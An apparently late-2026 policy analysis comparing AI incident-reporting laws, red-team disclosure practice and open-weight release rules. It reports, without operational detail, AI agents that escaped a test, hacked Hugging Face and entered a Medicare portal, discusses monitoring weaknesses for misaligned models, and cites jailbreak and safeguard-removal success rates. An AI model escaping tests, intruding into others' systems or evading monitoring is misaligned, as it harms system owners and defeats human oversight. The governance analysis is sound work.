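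Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and the breach almost certainly did not trigger it. Nobody died or was injured, the damage was far below $1 billion, and nothing in the published timeline suggests that the agent deceived OpenAI to evade its controls. The result would have been the same under the New York and Illinois laws.

It is less clear whether the EU Code required OpenAI to report the breach, but a cautious signatory would have done so. OpenAI had signed the Code, which covers incidents along a model's entire lifecycle and lists cyberattacks among those to be reported within five days. The AI Office could already enforce the Act by the time OpenAI documented the breach. But the agent was internal, and the Act's duties concern models that a company offers in the EU. OpenAI could also have argued that reading some program files was not a "serious" breach.

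If all four regimes had covered the breach and every reporting period had started on 12 August, the New York and Illinois reports would have been due on 15 August, the European one on 17 August and the Californian one on 27 August. OpenAI wrote to Australia two weeks after the last of these dates.

Even full compliance with all four regimes would not have guaranteed that Australia was told about the incident. All four direct ordinary incident reports to the regulator's own officials, and none requires the developer to notify the owner of the system its model entered. California's statute lets officials pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. New York's is looser and lets officials send reports to "other governmental entities".

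The deadlines would not have shortened the first 54 days either, because when each one starts depends on what the developer knows. A company that never examines its agents' logs may therefore never miss a deadline. The Code partly addresses this by requiring signatories to look for incidents, including in media reports and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report them. But an agency can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about, so the developer's own logs matter most.

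OpenAI found the Medicare breach only because it went back through its records after a larger incident in July, when its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. SB 53 did not cover that hack either, an omission that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called a mistake (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI had originally opposed the law, but in August it asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026), so a developer can evidently be sued over an incident that falls below the reporting threshold.

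The Medicare case shows a gap in the rules rather than a conflict between them, since no rule stopped OpenAI from telling Australia in August. A developer whose agent enters someone else's system should notify the owner promptly, even if no AI law requires it. The developer should also contact the country's cybersecurity agency directly, so that the warning doesn't depend on someone checking a public inbox.

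### Early reports and their errors

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the Australian agencies a detailed account, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026)). Its reason for waiting had some merit, because a developer that files a report on day 3 or 5 will often get something wrong.

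In the design-files example, the developer might report on day 5 that the agent copied 40 files, then discover on day 20 that it had copied 4,000 and entered a second company's server. That company would have lost two weeks in which it could have protected itself. False alarms also do harm, because they take investigators away from real incidents.

The developer also has to describe the same facts under different definitions. In its report to the AI Office, it would describe a cyberattack and explain the harm, the victim and the chain of events. In its report to Illinois, it would have to explain why the event is a critical safety incident, which means stating that the company's own model deceived it and became more dangerous. Lawyers will want to soften that statement, but officials in one state may pass a report to other authorities, and the company would find it hard to explain two accounts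 that differ in substance. It is safer to write one dated record of the facts, use it in every report and keep the legal classification separate.

The Code allows a developer's first report to be incomplete. That report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model, the available material on the model's involvement, the company's response and any recommendations to the authorities. The root cause analysis can come later. If the developer doesn't yet know one of the required facts, it notes that in the report. The deadlines also allow for "exceptional circumstances". If several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the developer can cover them in its reports on the first one, as long as it meets the first one's deadlines.

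The states require less in the initial report. Illinois requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. All three states let a developer amend its report when it learns more but set no schedule for updates, so a developer could correct its American reports each time it files a four-weekly European one. The states also exempt incident reports from public-records requests, and can accept an equivalent federal report instead of a state one once officials designate a suitable federal standard, as Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains.

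An honest mistake carries limited legal risk. Illinois prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts those made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The European Commission's position is that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts whether this will hold in practice. The doubt is fair, because a report can give an authority something to investigate even if it isn't an admission. But an authority that learns of the incident some other way will investigate it too, and will also ask why the developer didn't report it.

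An early report is most useful when it separates what the developer has confirmed from what it only suspects. In mid-August, OpenAI could probably have told Services Australia that an agent had got in through the public reporting interface and that OpenAI was still checking which data the agent had reached. The agency could have started looking for the vulnerability that day.

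## Publishing red-team findings and withholding dangerous detail

Developers send incident reports to officials, but they publish much more about their safety tests, including the results of red-teaming. Red-teaming is a deliberate attempt to make a model behave dangerously or to defeat its safeguards. A successful test reveals both a weakness in the model and how to exploit it. Outsiders need to know about the weakness to judge whether the model is safe to release, but instructions for exploiting it could help someone cause serious harm.

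The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this problem in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. The paper catalogues exceptions to the common presumption that spreading knowledge is good, and several apply to red-teaming. A data hazard is a specific piece of data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to information that is already public and so shows attackers where to look. A developer that redacts only the specific data removes the data hazard but may still publish the other two.

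### Reasons to publish

Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) that developers cannot find every serious flaw in their own models, because people use general-purpose models in far more ways than one company can test. They proposed a standard form for reporting flaws, disclosure programmes that protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared centre that passes each report to every affected company.

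A follow-up paper, *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026), surveyed 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems let the reporter stay anonymous. Eight had some arrangement for coordinating with other organisations, but recipients did not share reports by default. This matters most when one flaw affects several companies, as when the same prompt gets past the safeguards on all their models. Whoever finds the flaw has to notify each company separately, and any company that isn't told stays exposed. The paper also presents a tool that can send one report to several recipients. The survey compared forms and policies, so it can't show how much faster developers would fix flaws if they shared reports.

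Anthropic gave its competitors a warning of this kind in August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to those platforms, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have caught. Anthropic said it disclosed such failures partly to prompt other developers to look for the same gaps. An attacker gained little from the disclosure, because the filters had been back on for months.

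Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's reasoning. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of the risk report Anthropic issued in February 2026. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk in any case. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence not in the report. Someone who read only the conclusion would not have known how weak the report's evidence for it was.

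Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers can form their own views. Cotra says companies learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents, because sharing details privately with a competitor is legally and socially difficult. Cotra adds that publication would let independent scientists help set standards and would expose evaluators who are careless or too friendly to the company. This last argument also applies to Cotra's own employer, METR. METR did not publish the prompts it used to investigate the Hugging Face hack, and Cotra accepts that trade secrets and limited staff make complete openness impossible.

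### Reasons to hold back

*To Err is AI* (2024), a case study of a public red-teaming event, points out that disclosure informs users but also gives attackers a guide to flaws the developer has not yet fixed. A biology finding can be more dangerous, because if a model gave the testers expert help with a dangerous procedure, the transcript contains that help, and a reader could follow it without using the model.

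Publishing the exact prompts can also ruin the test, because they may end up in the training data of later models, which could then pass without being any safer. Some of Anthropic's evaluations leaked into its training data, according to The Next Web.

Evaluators have the same worry about developers, because testing a model through the company's interface gives the company the test prompts in readable form. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a technical report on this problem by Andrew Trask and colleagues. The alternative is to give the evaluator the model weights, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has ever done so to protect a test. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's small, cheap models, to try out a method for keeping both sides' secrets.

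Future models may also learn from published findings. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is, notes that Anthropic withheld specific weaknesses in its internal monitoring to keep them out of search indexes and training data. A model that learned about such weaknesses from its training data would be harder to supervise.

### What each instrument asks for

The EU Code separates what the regulator sees from what the public sees. By the time it releases a model, a signatory gives the AI Office a confidential Model Report. The report describes the model, the systemic risks the signatory assessed, the tests and their results, the safeguards, and the reasons for going ahead. For each relevant evaluation, it includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. The signatory must add any other transcript that materially affects the understanding of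 a risk, and can redact the report only where national security law requires it.

The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. It must describe the results and the safeguards at a high level, but the company may remove anything that would undermine its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

California's SB 53 relies more on publication. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and say how far outside evaluators took part. It may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted information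 for five years. The developer also regularly sends the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

The Californian rule has a loophole. Developers must justify their redactions, but the law requires them to publish only summaries, so a developer can avoid this duty by writing a summary with little detail. The main limit on this is the law's separate ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that wants the public to trust its summary should list the important things it left out, even if it redacted nothing.

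NIST issued a second draft of its voluntary guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), in January 2025. The guidance encourages developers to report publicly on how they assess and manage misuse risk, but to omit details that would help someone misuse a model. It leaves developers to decide which details those are.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives developers a way to share findings privately. In March 2025 it announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. No authority can fine a member for not sharing, and developers outside the Forum may never receive the information.

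Companies also have their own redaction rules. Anthropic (2025) gave two grounds for removing text from its pilot risk report: the text would directly increase the risk of misuse, or it would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify disclosure. Anthropic used essentially the same grounds in its later report on Claude Mythos Preview. On trade secrets, this policy is stricter than SB 53, which does not require a developer to weigh its commercial interest against the public's.

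### One biology finding in five layers

Suppose a developer tests whether its model could help someone with basic laboratory training complete a task that normally takes an expert. The testers bypass the model's safeguards and attempt the task 50 times with the model's help. They succeed 31 times, which is above the danger threshold of 25 in the developer's frontier safety policy. The developer can divide this finding into parts and decide separately who should receive each one.

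| Layer | EU Code | SB 53 | NIST AI 800-1 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer ran the test | AI Office; public in summary | Public, in summary | Public | Members |
| The result was above the threshold | AI Office; public at a high level | Public, in summary | Public | Members |
| The kind of method the testers used | AI Office; public if it doesn't weaken safeguards | Public, unless the developer redacts or omits it | Public in general terms, if safe | Members |
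| The exact prompts | AI Office, in samples | No required recipient | Not the public, if they would help misuse | Members that need to test for the same flaw |
| The model's output | AI Office, in samples | No required recipient | Not the public, if it would help misuse | Members, but few would need it |

Neither NIST nor the Forum imposes a duty to share, so their entries show who could sensibly receive each layer. The Forum's members can discuss the prompts without passing on the output. A competitor can run the same prompts on its own model to check whether they defeat its safeguards, without keeping a full record of the answers.

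The first two layers are the safest to publish and among the most useful. From the figure of 31 out of 50, outsiders can see how far the model exceeded the threshold, and the figure contains no biology. It creates some attention hazard, because an attacker can learn from it which model is worth trying. SB 53 requires the summary when the model is released, so the developer can reduce that risk by repairing the safeguards first or postponing the release.

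The third layer needs more judgement. Outsiders could learn a lot from knowing whether the testers only talked to the model or retrained it, since few attackers could retrain it. But a more precise description might let a skilled reader reconstruct the prompts. The developer could publish the broad category and note that it removed the specific technique because it might work on other companies' models. If SB 53 requires the document, this note would give the character of the redaction and the reason for it.

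The fourth and fifth layers should not be public, but under the Code, samples of both go to the AI Office. With 31 successes in 50 attempts, about three of five random transcripts would probably show a successful attempt. The developer would therefore be giving a government office material it wouldn't publish. Someone could steal the extra copies, so the developer should agree on a secure channel with the AI Office before sending anything.

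The developer can satisfy all four instruments by publishing the first two layers and a general account of the third, sending the AI Office the full Model Report, warning the other Forum members and keeping the originals. The instruments are in tension, but they do not strictly conflict. National security law could create a strict conflict if it barred the developer from giving the transcripts to a foreign authority, but the Code's exception for such laws would probably still let the developer comply with both the law and the Code.

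### METR's review and whether redaction misleads

A redacted report can mislead readers without containing a false statement, because the company being assessed chooses which evidence they see. Only people who have read the withheld text can check for this, and few have. METR had access to that text when it reviewed Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the argument for that rating, using Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that the rating was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that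 Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On that point, at least, the redacted version gave too favourable a picture. This could happen without bad faith on Anthropic's part, because the details most worth hiding from an attacker or a future model are those that show where monitoring fails. A company that removes them also removes the evidence against itself. The same bias is likely wherever a developer redacts weaknesses in its safeguards.

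The review is limited evidence of how often this happens. It covers one section of one company's report, and Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on what Anthropic wrote in the internal version. The redactions did not change their view of the overall risk.

METR assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions.

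Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review a draft of the August report's section on misalignment, with access to internal documents. According to The Next Web, Claude objected that Anthropic had fully redacted one of the most informative incidents about the model's alignment, and argued that the company could have published an abstracted version. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, but Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. Dividing the account into layers of detail might have let Anthropic say what kind of event it was without explaining how it happened.

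A more serious case came in November. METR had examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, with far more access than for the October review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic was protecting its lead, which has little to do with withholding weapons recipes, though a reader who worries about the pace of AI development may also see a safety benefit. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to trust its judgement on much of the evidence, which is the situation Cotra wants to avoid.

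An outside reviewer can reduce the damage from withholding evidence by saying whether that evidence would strengthen or weaken the published conclusions. An attacker learns almost nothing from the statement that withheld examples make the monitoring look weaker, but the statement corrects the public's impression. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted that statement, but it did neither.

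METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that, for its November work, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the missing information. In that review, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Rather than rely on goodwill, developers should include the same right in every contract for an outside review, along with the right to say in which direction the redacted evidence points.

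### Fixed delays and flaws that nobody can patch

Software security researchers have long handled this problem by telling the vendor about a flaw privately and publishing after a set time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days. If the vendor issues a fix within that time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix. The deadline prevents a vendor from ignoring the flaw indefinitely, and publication does limited harm because the fix stops the attack.

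The EU Code requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models after release. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. In return, the evaluators must not deliberately endanger the public or misuse private data, and they must follow the company's disclosure procedure. That procedure can't delay publication for more than 30 business days unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publishing the findings would materially increase systemic risk.

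Legal protection matters because the tests often look like attacks. A researcher who gets past a model's safeguards may be breaking the company's terms of use and can lose their account or receive a legal threat. The Code's promise covers evaluators a signatory has admitted, so a researcher who finds a flaw through an ordinary account can't count on it. SB 53 protects certain employees who raise concerns, but not outside researchers. Developers can fill this gap by publishing a promise not to take action against good-faith testing, as Longpre and colleagues proposed in 2025 and NIST's draft recommends.

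The fixed delay works less well for AI models because developers often can't fix the flaw completely. In the biology example, the developer could train the model to refuse the testers' prompts, but slightly different wording might still work. The original prompts might also work on another company's model, so one company's repair doesn't make them safe to publish. And a developer that has released its model weights can't make anyone install a fix.

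Sometimes a warning is the only available remedy. *To Err is AI* describes a red-teaming event in which participants reported failures when the open language model OLMo gave legal advice. The team updated the documentation to exclude legal advice from the model's intended uses. That helps an honest user who reads the documentation, but it would not stop someone who wanted to misuse the model.

Dangerous biology in a transcript is even harder to deal with, because a procedure that works will still work after the developer has repaired the model. A 90-day delay would therefore only postpone the harm. Publication might become safe if someone develops a vaccine or another defence, but nobody can set that date in advance.

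Weaknesses in monitoring are closer to ordinary software flaws. A METR researcher spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched, according to rud.is. Anthropic has good reason to keep the unpatched ones secret. Once it has fixed a vulnerability and checked that the fix works, it has much less reason to withhold the description, which other developers could use to check their own systems.

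A developer can keep the fixed deadline for the parts of a finding that are safe to publish. If an outside researcher reported the biology flaw, both sides could agree to announce within 30 business days that the safeguards had failed, how serious the failure was and whether the developer had repaired them. The prompts could stay secret until other affected developers had tested their own models, and the output would stay secret indefinitely.

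The developer shouldn't decide alone what falls under the Code's exception for dangerous findings, because it could use the exception to hide an embarrassing result. If the researcher disagrees with its decision, an external evaluator with biology expertise could read the transcript and say publicly whether the danger justifies the delay.

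## Releasing model weights and keeping them secure

Some standards encourage developers to publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, while others require developers to guard them against theft. Developers can't cut out the dangerous parts and publish the rest, as they can with a test report, because anyone who has the weights can run the whole model and alter it.

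### What researchers and attackers gain from a download

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Few such models are fully open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable releases, none of which included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

Even so, outsiders can do a lot with the weights alone. A researcher who has them can trace what happens inside the model, retrain it and repeat an experiment years later on exactly the same model, while one who uses a closed model through the company's interface can usually only send it text and read the replies. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, says users can also keep their data private, cut costs and build on a model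 that its provider can't change or shut down.

Attackers benefit from the permanence of released weights too. AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". If a developer discovers a month after release that its model is good at cyberattacks, it can't recall the copies even if it takes the file off its own site.

Safeguards are also easy to lose once the weights are released. A company that hosts its own model can screen each request and close the accounts of people who misuse it, but it can do neither when the model runs on someone else's computer. A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, but the downloader can undo much of that with further training.

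Some models have few safeguards to remove. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past the next version's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. The same techniques failed against Anthropic's safeguarded models. Fasano and colleagues published this for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but SaferAI's result for the earlier model is consistent with their findings.

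### Exemptions for open models and duties to protect weights

The EU AI Act exempts open-source developers from writing the technical documentation that other providers keep for regulators and for companies that build on the model. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and basic information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. The exemption doesn't cover copyright obligations or models that pose systemic risk, as Prović (2025) explains in *From Code to Compliance*.

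That cut-off makes sense because letting outsiders examine a model reduces the need for documentation but doesn't make a dangerous model safer. The cut-off means that a developer whose model exceeds 10^25 operations can't reduce its duties by releasing the model openly.

The EU Code requires signatories to protect the weights of models with systemic risk. Each signatory sets a security goal specifying which attackers its defences must stop, including at least insiders and outside attackers without state backing. The goal must take account of the model's present and expected capabilities. The duty ends when the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, so the Code does not prohibit open release.

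Before accepting a model's risks and releasing it, a signatory to the Code must consider whether its safeguards would withstand attacks such as retraining, given how it plans to distribute the model. A filter on the company's servers can count in favour of a hosted model but not a downloadable one. The Code also exempts a model from the security duty if it is less capable than at least one model anyone can already download.

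The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for a supportive environment for open models but left developers to decide whether to release their weights. It also asked agencies to help companies protect their AI from hackers and insiders. By July 2026 the US government was moving to restrict the use of Chinese open models in the United States, according to Trivium China, a research firm. Mozilla reports that the government debated a ban that summer and decided against it. American companies have continued to publish weights, and Amazon released those of its Ergo model on 1 December. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they secure their unreleased weights, but it doesn't prevent them from releasing those weights.

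Frontier safety policies can be stricter. Google DeepMind's policy has used the five security levels that the research organisation RAND defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). A company at the first level can stop amateurs. At the second level it can stop professional hackers looking for easy targets, and at the third it can stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The fourth level is meant to stop routine operations by the most capable states, and the fifth their highest-priority operations.

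In May 2025 Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon of mass destruction. It designed the measures mainly to stop attackers without state backing. Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, said in its 2025 policy that it would not release a model at its "high" risk level until it had reduced the risk. Policies like these rule out open release above the danger level, since publishing a model's weights makes them available to every attacker on RAND's scale.

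China's draft export controls, published on 16 October 2026, treat a model differently before and after its release. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they cover 23 AI technologies. They would apply when a company deploys a model containing them overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through a website, app or programming interface. The controls would exempt technology already public through an open-source release or academic paper, and other open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

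Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that China's draft export controls would prohibit some exports, including the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) adds that the draft would prohibit exporting technology for generating malicious code and restrict exporting technology for discovering vulnerabilities. GLM-5.3 does both, and anyone can already download it and could still download it under the controls.

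Until the final rules arrive, developers must register certain transfers in advance. DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing by 22 October, according to a state-affiliated account cited in *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Beijing has a reason to keep allowing open release, because Chinese companies spend far less on hardware than their American rivals. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes open release as a way to compensate, since developers around the world improve the models.

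A Chinese developer could face a strict conflict if the EU's AI Office demanded a copy of its model weights and Beijing refused to license the transfer. The parties could probably avoid this, because the AI Office can test a model through an interface, which the draft doesn't restrict.

### The marginal-risk argument

Developers who want to publish weights often argue that a release should be judged by the harm it adds to what is already available. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues developed this approach in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). The argument runs as follows:

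1. A release is responsible only for harm that would not have happened without it.
2. Without the release, attackers would still have other open models, closed models, search engines and human experts.
3. If the new model gives attackers little beyond these, it adds little harm.
4. Open weights have benefits for research, competition and defence.
5. A developer should therefore publish the weights if the benefits outweigh the added harm.

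A developer should compare the world with its release to the world without it. That comparison depends on what counts as already available. A closed model may be just as capable as the new one, but its developer can refuse requests and block accounts. Neither measure stops an attacker who has downloaded an open model. The developer should therefore compare the new model with other open models, plus whatever attackers can actually get out of the closed ones.

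People also tend to treat a capability as available before it is. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* made this kind of argument in June 2026 about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had restricted because of its hacking skills. Yet Fasano and colleagues treat GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced only in August, as the open model that made comparable skills available to everyone, so the June argument described what attackers would soon have.

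### How far open models trail closed ones

A developer can use the time open models take to catch up to estimate how much harm it would add. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured this lag by finding the date when a publicly available closed model first reached each leading open model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

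The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* had earlier reported a gap of four to seven months for two older open models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The two organisations used different tests, so the figures don't show that the gap grew again in the autumn.

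The choice of test matters in other subjects too. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train their models on public test questions, deliberately or not, so public scores may understate the gap.

Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that matches the best closed ones, and attackers would use it to cause an extra $200 million of damage a month until an equally capable open model would have arrived anyway. If open models trail closed ones by three months overall, the release adds $600 million of damage. But if the model's main danger is hacking, where the gap is about six and a half months, the release adds $1.3 billion. By using the overall gap, the company would underestimate the harm by more than half.

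Both figures are probably too low for a model that the company hasn't yet offered to anyone. Raschka points out that companies may reach these scores earlier with private models, which would put open models further behind the best unreleased ones. The calculation also depends on someone else publishing an equivalent model anyway, which is less certain if other developers are waiting to see what this company does.

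The damage per month is harder to estimate. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to Firefox users. The model used these fixes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each. In more complex simulations by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, though this was the firm's best result for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026).

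Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that an open release of Mythos Preview in April would have sped up existing trends without causing a "step change in risk". After a wave of serious vulnerabilities came to light in October, Lambert largely stood by that view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026) but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert also noted that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get victims to visit a malicious website.

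The October wave doesn't settle the question, because defenders also find more vulnerabilities when they search harder. Even if Lambert is right, early attacks still do damage, and defenders lose time. Anthropic's partners used their early access to Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

### Small additions that accumulate

A developer can apply the marginal-risk test correctly and still contribute to a large increase in risk. Suppose hackers cause $10 billion of damage a year, and developers agree to publish a model only if it would raise that figure by less than 5 percent. Over three years, twelve developers each publish a model that raises it by 4 percent. Every release passes the test, but annual damage rises by 60 percent, to $16 billion.

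This happens because each model becomes part of what is "already available" when the next developer decides. Developers could instead measure every release against the original $10 billion. The second model would then bring the total increase to 8.2 percent and fail. But with a fixed starting point, a developer would also have to withhold a model identical to one anyone can download, even though withholding it would protect nobody.

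It is better for a developer to use two tests when deciding whether to release a model's weights. The first compares the model with what attackers already have, to see what the release would add. The second is an absolute limit on how dangerous a published model may be, whatever other companies have released. A frontier safety policy with fixed danger levels supplies that limit, unless a clause lets the developer relax it when rivals relax theirs.

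Some of the EU Code's requirements depend on how a model compares with others, so they change as new models are released. When one company publishes the weights of a powerful model, signatories can stop meeting the Code's security goals for every less capable model they hold. CSET also points out that the Code calls for public summaries only for a model that could pose more risk than others already on the EU market. As the models on the market become riskier, developers can therefore publish less about new ones.

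### One developer with two models

Suppose a company that has signed the Code trains two models, each using between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. It removes each model's safeguards by retraining, as an attacker could, and then has it attempt 20 simulated attacks on a corporate network. The company's policy sets the danger threshold at 8 successes, and it uses the same limit for acceptable risk under the Code. The best open-weight model succeeds 6 times. The company's smaller model succeeds 5 times and its larger one 13 times.

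The company can publish the smaller model's weights if the model also tests below the limits for the Code's other risks, such as biological weapons. Attackers can already download an open model that is better at hacking, so the release adds little harm, and it serves the US policy of encouraging open models. The company must still give the AI Office full documentation and a risk assessment, because the open-source exemption does not apply above 10^25 operations. It could perhaps skip the Code's security measures before release, but that would be unwise if its model is better at biology than the existing open model.

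The larger model is well above the threshold. The company's policy requires it to protect the weights, the Code requires it to meet a security goal, and publishing them would more than double the number of simulated attacks that a downloader could carry out. The company can still sell access through its own servers if its filters and monitoring reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

The standards don't strictly conflict for either model, because no rule requires the company to publish weights. There is still a tension with the larger model, since outside researchers cannot freely study the model that most needs study.

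Suppose that seven months later another developer publishes a model that succeeds 14 times. The marginal-risk argument then favours releasing the larger model, and the Code's security duty may no longer apply. The company's policy still prohibits publication, because 13 successes exceed its threshold of 8. The company could raise that threshold if it had evidence that 13 successes had become less dangerous, for instance because defenders had fixed the weaknesses used in the simulations. Withholding the weights protects people less after the other developer's release, but that release doesn't make the larger model safe.

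### Staged release, vetted access and delay

One option between a closed model and an immediate download is a staged release, in which the developer starts with a small group and widens access as it learns more. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, giving trusted partners access first and launching a service for finding vulnerabilities in code (*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026)). The weights were public by September. A researcher at the consultancy Concordia AI said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese lab had publicly justified a delay in releasing weights on safety grounds (*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026)).

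Z.ai said it had protected the model by screening risky requests, monitoring its work and training it to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is built into the weights, and Fasano and colleagues found the safeguards easy to bypass. Defenders got a few weeks to prepare, but a model released in stages still has to be safe without the company's servers once people can download it.

Under vetted access, a developer keeps the weights on its own machines and lets approved researchers examine the model's internals or retrain a copy there. Researchers get much of what they would get from a download, and the developer can cut off anyone who misuses the model. But the developer decides whom to approve and could exclude its critics. An independent panel could choose the researchers instead.

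A developer can also delay publication until a set date or until certain conditions hold. Waiting for conditions is safer, because no one knows how quickly open models will catch up or defenders will fix their software.

The table below shows how these options fit the rules for a model above its developer's danger threshold, such as the larger model in the example. The last column applies only if the developer is Chinese.

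| Option | EU Code | Company policy | US preference for open models | China's draft controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Served | May need registration or a licence first |
| Staged release ending in open weights | Early stages can satisfy it; the last cannot while the risk is unacceptable | Same | Served at the last stage | Online access is outside the controls; publication may need a licence |
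| Vetted access on the developer's servers | Satisfied if the weights are secure and the risk is acceptable | Satisfied if the weights meet its security level | Partly served | Probably outside the controls |
| Delayed release | Satisfied during the delay; publication needs a new assessment | Satisfied during the delay; publication must wait until the policy allows it | Served later | Publication may need a licence |

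The AI Act's open-source exemption requires public weights, so a developer that first releases a smaller model to selected partners in the EU must prepare the full documentation for that stage, even if it plans to publish the weights a month later.

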